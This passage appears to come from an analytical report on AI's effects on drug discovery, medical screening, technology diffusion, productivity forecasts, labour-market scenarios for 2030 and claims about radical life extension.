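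In two Phase III trials, 69% to 71% of psoriasis patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. About 30% of those on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, according to the American managed-care journal AJMC (2025). Serious medical problems occurred in 3% of patients on zasocitinib, 1.5% on the rival pill apremilast and under 1% on placebo, according to AJMC (2026). Part of the difference from placebo may be due to patients spending less time on placebo, because psoriasis trials usually move placebo patients to a real drug after a few months.

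Rentosertib is a better test of AI because both its target and its molecule came from AI. In a Phase IIa trial of 71 Chinese patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. The patients were split among several doses, so each group was very small. The Phase III trial will treat about 320 people for a year.

The largest trial tested intismeran, an mRNA treatment for melanoma. After surgeons remove a patient's tumour, software picks out its mutations, and Moderna makes a treatment that trains the immune system to recognise them. AJMC's *Moderna, Merck mRNA Cancer Vaccine Succeeds in Late-Stage Trial* (2026) describes the trial, in which all 1,137 patients received the existing drug pembrolizumab. The two-thirds who also received intismeran lived longer without the cancer returning than the rest.

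The companies had not published the size of the effect when Practical Dermatology's *INTerpath-001* (2026) reported the result in August. In a smaller earlier trial, intismeran cut the risk of recurrence or death over five years by 49%, though OncLive (2026) gives a range equivalent to 11% to 71%. Researchers are still collecting data on overall survival, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The trial also cannot show how much AI contributed, because no group received an mRNA treatment with targets chosen without AI.

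### Safer molecules, the same problem in Phase II

The most widely cited success rates come from a Boston Consulting Group analysis of drugs from companies that specialise in AI. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of 24 molecules had passed Phase I by the end of 2023, compared with a historical industry rate of 40% to 65%. Only about 40% passed Phase II, which the analysis described as normal.

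The usual explanation is that Phase I mostly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. AI seems to be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI has not yet reduced the risk that acting on the target won't help patients.

Andreas Bender and colleagues give AI less credit for the Phase I results, because most AI projects have chosen well-understood targets and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. The Phase II result is very uncertain because it comes from only ten drugs, four of which succeeded. A true success rate anywhere between about 12% and 74% would be consistent with that. The 40% rate is similar to older averages but higher than Norstella's more recent figure of 28% for the whole industry.

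Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, makes a fairer comparison, between small companies that use AI and small companies that don't. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI drugs passed Phase I, a far higher rate than the other drugs, and the two groups did about equally well in Phase II. Too few drugs had finished Phase III to compare. The sample was small, but IQVIA checked that AI had been involved.

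If 75% of drugs passed Phase I and the other rates stayed the same, the chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. Companies would then need about nine drugs in Phase I for each approval instead of 15. But they would still need about seven Phase II programmes, so the savings would come from the smallest trials. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) expects drug ideas that cost little to produce to lengthen the queue for Phase II. Programmers who used AI hit a similar limit, writing far more code but releasing only a little more software.

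Several well-known candidates have already failed:

- Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and the company cut back its list of projects.
- Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial, as Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports.
- DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, seemed safe in Phase I, but its developers dropped it. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that companies often make such decisions for commercial reasons.
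- Schrödinger stopped work on SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two deaths related to the treatment, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

Venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, according to Primack and Rychlewski, who also cite a paper in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited." Bringing one drug to market costs roughly $2.6 billion, mostly for trials and the drugs that fail in them, according to ProMarket. At that price, $40 billion would pay for about 15 drugs. A drug that entered Phase I in 2020 would not normally win approval until about 2030, so it is too early to conclude that the money was wasted.

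### Proteins from general-purpose models

Until recently, designing new proteins required specialised biology models. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could do much of the work by reasoning and writing code, though specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

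An 11% success rate is useful because laboratories can test many designs at once. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, testing 26 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds, though a difficult target could require many more.

Binding is an early step, though. A protein that binds to its target may not change what the target does, or it may break down too quickly in the blood or provoke an immune reaction. A company would still have to test it in animals and take it through all three phases of clinical trials. Better binders also don't solve the main problem in Phase II, which is that the target may not matter much to the disease.

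### AI in drug factories

Drug makers use AI for much the same jobs as other manufacturers. Many modern drugs come from living cells in large tanks. Sensors track temperature, acidity and oxygen, and software trained on past batches can suggest when to feed the cells or warn that a batch is going wrong. Cameras check vials for cracks and stray particles. In tablet plants, software can use a beam of light to estimate how much drug each tablet contains, so staff send fewer samples to the laboratory.

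Regulators may require a company that changes an approved process to show that the product is still the same, so the company can't easily use software that keeps changing the settings as it learns.

No public study appears to have measured how AI in drug factories has affected medicine prices or shortages. The American factory surveys found early productivity losses, but they do not establish whether drug makers had similar losses. AI in factories could have only a small effect on the price of medicines that, like insulin, already cost very little to make.

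Better quality control could matter more for shortages. The FDA's *Drug Shortages: Root Causes and Potential Solutions* (2019) linked 62% of the shortages it studied to manufacturing or quality problems. Software that catches contamination early might prevent some of these. But the FDA found that buyers rarely reward manufacturers for reliable quality, and that companies have little reason to keep making low-profit drugs. The factories most likely to cause a shortage may therefore be the least able to pay for AI.

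Treatments such as intismeran could benefit more from better manufacturing, because each patient needs a different product and the manufacturer can't spread the cost of a batch over thousands of people.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Doctors already use AI to look for disease, and a large randomised trial has reported results for patients. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in The Lancet on about 106,000 Swedish women who had mammograms (breast X-rays). For half of the women, two radiologists read every scan, as is normal. For the other half, software rated the risk of each scan and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read the riskiest.

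Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and false alarms were no more common. Cancers that women discovered between screenings, known as interval cancers, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interval cancers affect fewer than 2 in 1,000 women, so even a trial this large had too few cases to detect a modest improvement.

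Interim results showed that the number of readings fell by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by the cancer news service ecancer. If each reading takes as long as before, the same radiologists could screen almost 80% more women.

The health gain is less certain. For every 100 cancers in the group without AI, screening found about 74, and 26 appeared before the next appointment. The trial's percentages imply that in an equally large group with AI, screening found about 95, and 23 appeared before the next appointment. AI therefore found 21 more cancers at screening, but only about three fewer appeared between appointments. Some of the other 18 would probably have been found at a later screening. Others may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need.

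Longer survival after diagnosis would not show that AI detection lengthens lives either. Suppose a woman will die of breast cancer at 70 whatever her doctors do. If they find it at 66, she survives four years after diagnosis, and if AI finds it at 64, she survives six, but she does not live any longer.

Researchers would need to compare deaths in the two groups, which the trial has not yet done. Penicillin's effect on Italian death rates was visible within three years because untreated pneumonia can kill in days. Breast cancer often takes a decade or more to kill, so the comparison would have to continue well into the 2030s. If Swedish clinics start using AI for everyone in the meantime, the difference between the groups will shrink.

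## Adoption speeds and projections for AI

Forecasts of AI's effect on living standards depend on how soon people start to use it and how soon they hand it much of their work. Past technologies usually took decades to reach most countries, and poor countries then used them far less than rich ones.

### Measuring the delay

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated the *adoption lag*, the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given place, for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Few countries recorded when they first used a telephone or a tractor, but many counted how many they had later. Comin and Hobijn worked out the arrival date from the shape of the growth in those numbers. In their model, new versions of a technology keep arriving, and the first few add far more than later ones. Use therefore climbs steeply at first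 and then flattens. A simplified version is:

ln Y = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D)

Y is the amount of the technology in use in year t, τ is the year it was invented, and D is the adoption lag. The terms b and c describe how the technology normally spreads, and a is higher in countries that use it more.

The telephone, for example, was invented in 1876, so a country with a lag of 10 years had had telephones for 54 years by 1940. If c is 1, the last term adds 1/54, or 1.9%, to that year's growth. A country with a lag of 50 years had had them for only 14 years, so the term adds 1/14, or 7.1%. Because the lag is estimated from how fast the curve is flattening, the method can distinguish a country that started late from one that started early but has few telephones.

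Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted technologies an average of 47 years after their invention. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in this lag, and differences between countries explained 18%. Newer technologies spread faster, and this acceleration began long before computers. Comin and Hobijn estimate that differences in adoption lags account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries.

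Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies and got an average of 41 years.

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines | 1779 | 117 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 |
| Synthetic fertiliser | 1910 | 48 |
| Solar cells | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
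| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Solar cells show that a newer technology does not always spread faster. The shortest lags are also underestimates. The 4G data end in 2023, so they cannot include a lag of more than 14 years, and the average leaves out any country that still had no network.

### Arriving everywhere, used unevenly

Poor countries have largely caught up in when they get new technologies. I get the following figures from the regressions by Fink and colleagues.

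The estimates imply a typical adoption lag of about 93 years in developing economies and 39 in advanced ones for a technology invented in 1820. For one invented in 1980, the lag is about 13 years in both.

Countries also differ in how much they use a technology once they have it. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that non-Western countries used them about 47% as intensively as Western ones, after allowing for income. The gap was larger for recent inventions than for old ones. The regressions by Fink and colleagues show the same pattern, with intensity in developing economies falling from about 52% of the advanced-economy level for a technology invented in 1820 to 33% for one invented in 1980.

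Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, technology accounts for about three-quarters of this widening, mostly because in the nineteenth century new technologies reached non-Western countries later, and in the twentieth those countries used them less intensively. Comin and Mestieri do not explain why use diverged. Weak schools or unreliable electricity could hold back both technology and income, so the result does not prove that more machines alone would have closed the gap.

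Mobile networks seem to be an exception to the pattern. Fink and colleagues put the intensity of 4G in developing economies at 135% of the level in advanced economies. But they measured how many people live within reach of a signal, which includes people who cannot afford a phone.

### First use and heavy use of AI

Generative AI reached most countries almost at once, because anyone with an internet connection could try it. 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's estimates, says that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 28.8% in the richer Global North, 16.2% in the Global South and 33.0% in the United States.

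The gap in AI use between North and South grew from 9.8 percentage points in early 2025 to 12.6 a year later. But use grew by about a quarter in both groups, so the North's rate stayed at about 1.8 times the South's.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 70.1% of people in the Global North and 48.2% in the Global South have digital skills. Among people with those skills, about 39% in the North and 32% in the South used AI. If the South's skilled people had used AI at the North's rate, the gap in AI use between the two regions would have shrunk only from 12.1 to 8.6 percentage points. Most of the gap therefore comes from missing skills and internet access, which a cheaper chatbot would not fix. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also identifies weak management and institutions as obstacles.

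These figures count anyone who used AI at all. Heavier use is growing quickly in the United States, where the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*).

The gap between first use and heavy use is wider among companies. About 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by mid-2026 AI affected tasks making up 14% of the economy's work, and that people used it about one time in ten when doing them, which comes to 1.4% of all work. The estimate is deliberately cautious, but it helps explain why AI has so far had little visible effect on national productivity.

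### One formula, two forecasts

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 forecasts of how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both multiply estimates of the same four quantities.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
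| Share of those tasks worth handing to AI | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving on them | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The two forecasts differ roughly tenfold because three moderate differences in their inputs multiply together. The first accounts for almost half of the gap. If pay rose in line with TFP, someone paid $60,000 would earn about $400 more a year by the end of the decade under Acemoglu's forecast and about $4,100 more under Aghion and Bunel's.

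Acemoglu took the 23% from a study of which computer vision tasks a firm could automate for less than it would pay people to do them. That is a narrow basis for a forecast about systems that also write, program and reason. His first two inputs imply that AI will be doing 4.6% of the economy's work after ten years. Korinek and colleagues estimate that it was already doing 1.4% in mid-2026, and heavy use was rising fast. His forecast of AI's share of work now looks low, although the two measures are defined slightly differently.

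The cost saving could still lead to smaller gains than the formula predicts. For example, a programmer may write code much faster without releasing much more software, and the formula would count the full saving on the code. But it also leaves out new products and faster research, so either forecast could be too low.

Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, expects AI to raise productivity sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, because computers raised it sooner than steam did. He doubts that the gains will be as spectacular as some enthusiasts project.

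### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios through the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in people's expectations of how powerful AI will be. The paper gives no probabilities, and one of its authors told Axios that the scenarios "are not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

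The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, about 62% of the total, have management, professional, sales and office jobs, and AI can take over some of their tasks. Other workers, such as builders and electricians, are not directly affected. The upper part of the table gives the assumptions and the lower part the results.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
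| *Assumptions* | | | |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Results* | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
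| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The first two assumptions determine most of the growth. In the modest scenario, AI remains a useful tool for a few tasks. In the substantial scenario, it does three times as much work and does it somewhat better. In the extreme scenario, it does about half of what cognitive workers did in 2025 and more than doubles productivity on those tasks. TFP is then 13% higher, and GDP rises by much more because the higher return on capital attracts investment.

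The last two assumptions determine how much of the gain workers receive. In the extreme scenario, AI mostly works alone and creates no new tasks for people, so only growth offsets the displacement effect. Total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI (45.2% of an economy 32.4% larger equals about 60% of the economy without AI), and all of the extra income goes to owners of capital. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its level without AI would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined.

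The extreme scenario also assumes that displaced cognitive workers find it much harder than usual to change occupation, which partly explains why nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. That rate also depends heavily on how quickly employers cut pay. If wages adjusted at once, cognitive unemployment would be only 2.6%, but cognitive wages would fall by more than 42%. If wages hardly moved, cognitive unemployment would reach 24%.

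The average wage depends on how quickly firms can add capital such as data centres. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7% higher than without AI. With a much less flexible supply of capital, the wage is 9.2% lower, and with an unlimited supply it is 30% higher.

AI could hurt workers even without extreme advances in technology. Korinek and colleagues also modelled a combination of the substantial scenario's technology, the extreme scenario's disruption and a slow supply of capital. GDP was 7.2% higher, but labour income fell by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. This is a large-scale version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's "so-so" technology.

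The extreme scenario would require AI's share of work to grow about 21-fold between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, doubling roughly every nine and a half months. Near-daily use of AI among American adults recently grew faster than that, but sustaining the required pace for three and a half years would be much harder because firms would have to reorganise around the technology.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says that self-improving AI would probably drive the extreme scenario. Its model does not show this happening, because AI capability is an input. Faster research adds less than 1% to labour productivity in every scenario, because physical work such as laboratory experiments holds research back. This estimate is probably a lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the feedback between better AI and faster research.

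Other omissions make the scenarios understate the harm to workers. In the scenarios, displaced workers who change occupation immediately earn the full wage in their new field, whereas the long-serving men in Pennsylvania lost pay for years. The scenarios also leave out the jobs lost when unemployed people cut their spending.

The model also leaves out health. In the extreme scenario, about 14 million more Americans would be unemployed. Yu, Kezios and colleagues estimate 19 extra deaths per 10,000 person-years after a layoff. Applied to those 14 million people, that rate gives about 26,000 extra deaths a year, with an uncertainty range of about 1,400 to 50,000. Better public support could lower the number.

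Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran their answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher in 2030. Respondents disagreed widely, with about 30% expecting AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it and 49% expecting it to at least halve the time.

### Could AI double the human lifespan?

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He listed a lifespan of about 150 years among the possible results, arguing that life expectancy had nearly doubled in the twentieth century and that another century's worth of progress might double it again.

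The same month, the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues published *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* in Nature Aging. They studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and eight of the world's longest-lived countries, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed overall. They think it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men will live to 100.

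Olshansky and colleagues have the better argument about the trend. Much of the twentieth century's gain in life expectancy came from saving children, and a child who survives an infection may live another 75 years. Few children now die in rich countries, and an 80-year-old who survives a heart attack gains far less time. Adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age, so halving them at every age would add about eight years of life. Raising life expectancy from 80 to 150 would take almost nine halvings, a 99.8% cut in death rates at every age.

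Besides the trend, Amodei pointed to drugs that lengthen the lives of rats and to animals that live much longer than people, and he hoped that reliable biological markers of ageing would allow faster trials. Olshansky and colleagues' conclusion applies only if medicine does not markedly slow ageing itself. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether AI can find a way to do that, a question that cannot be answered from past death rates.

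Demographers have been too pessimistic about life expectancy before. In 2002 Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed that the highest female life expectancy in the world had risen by almost three months a year since 1840, repeatedly passing supposed limits.

Newer evidence favours a slowdown in life expectancy gains. In 2025 José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas forecast that no generation born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries would live to 100 on average. American life expectancy reached a record 79.0 years in 2024, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that was only slightly above its level ten years earlier. Fewer overdose deaths and the end of the pandemic explain much of the recovery.

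Amodei's forecast has not yet failed. It counts from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026, so its earliest deadline falls between 2031 and 2036. An anti-ageing drug that entered trials in 2027 and took the usual nine years to complete them would be ready for regulators in 2036.
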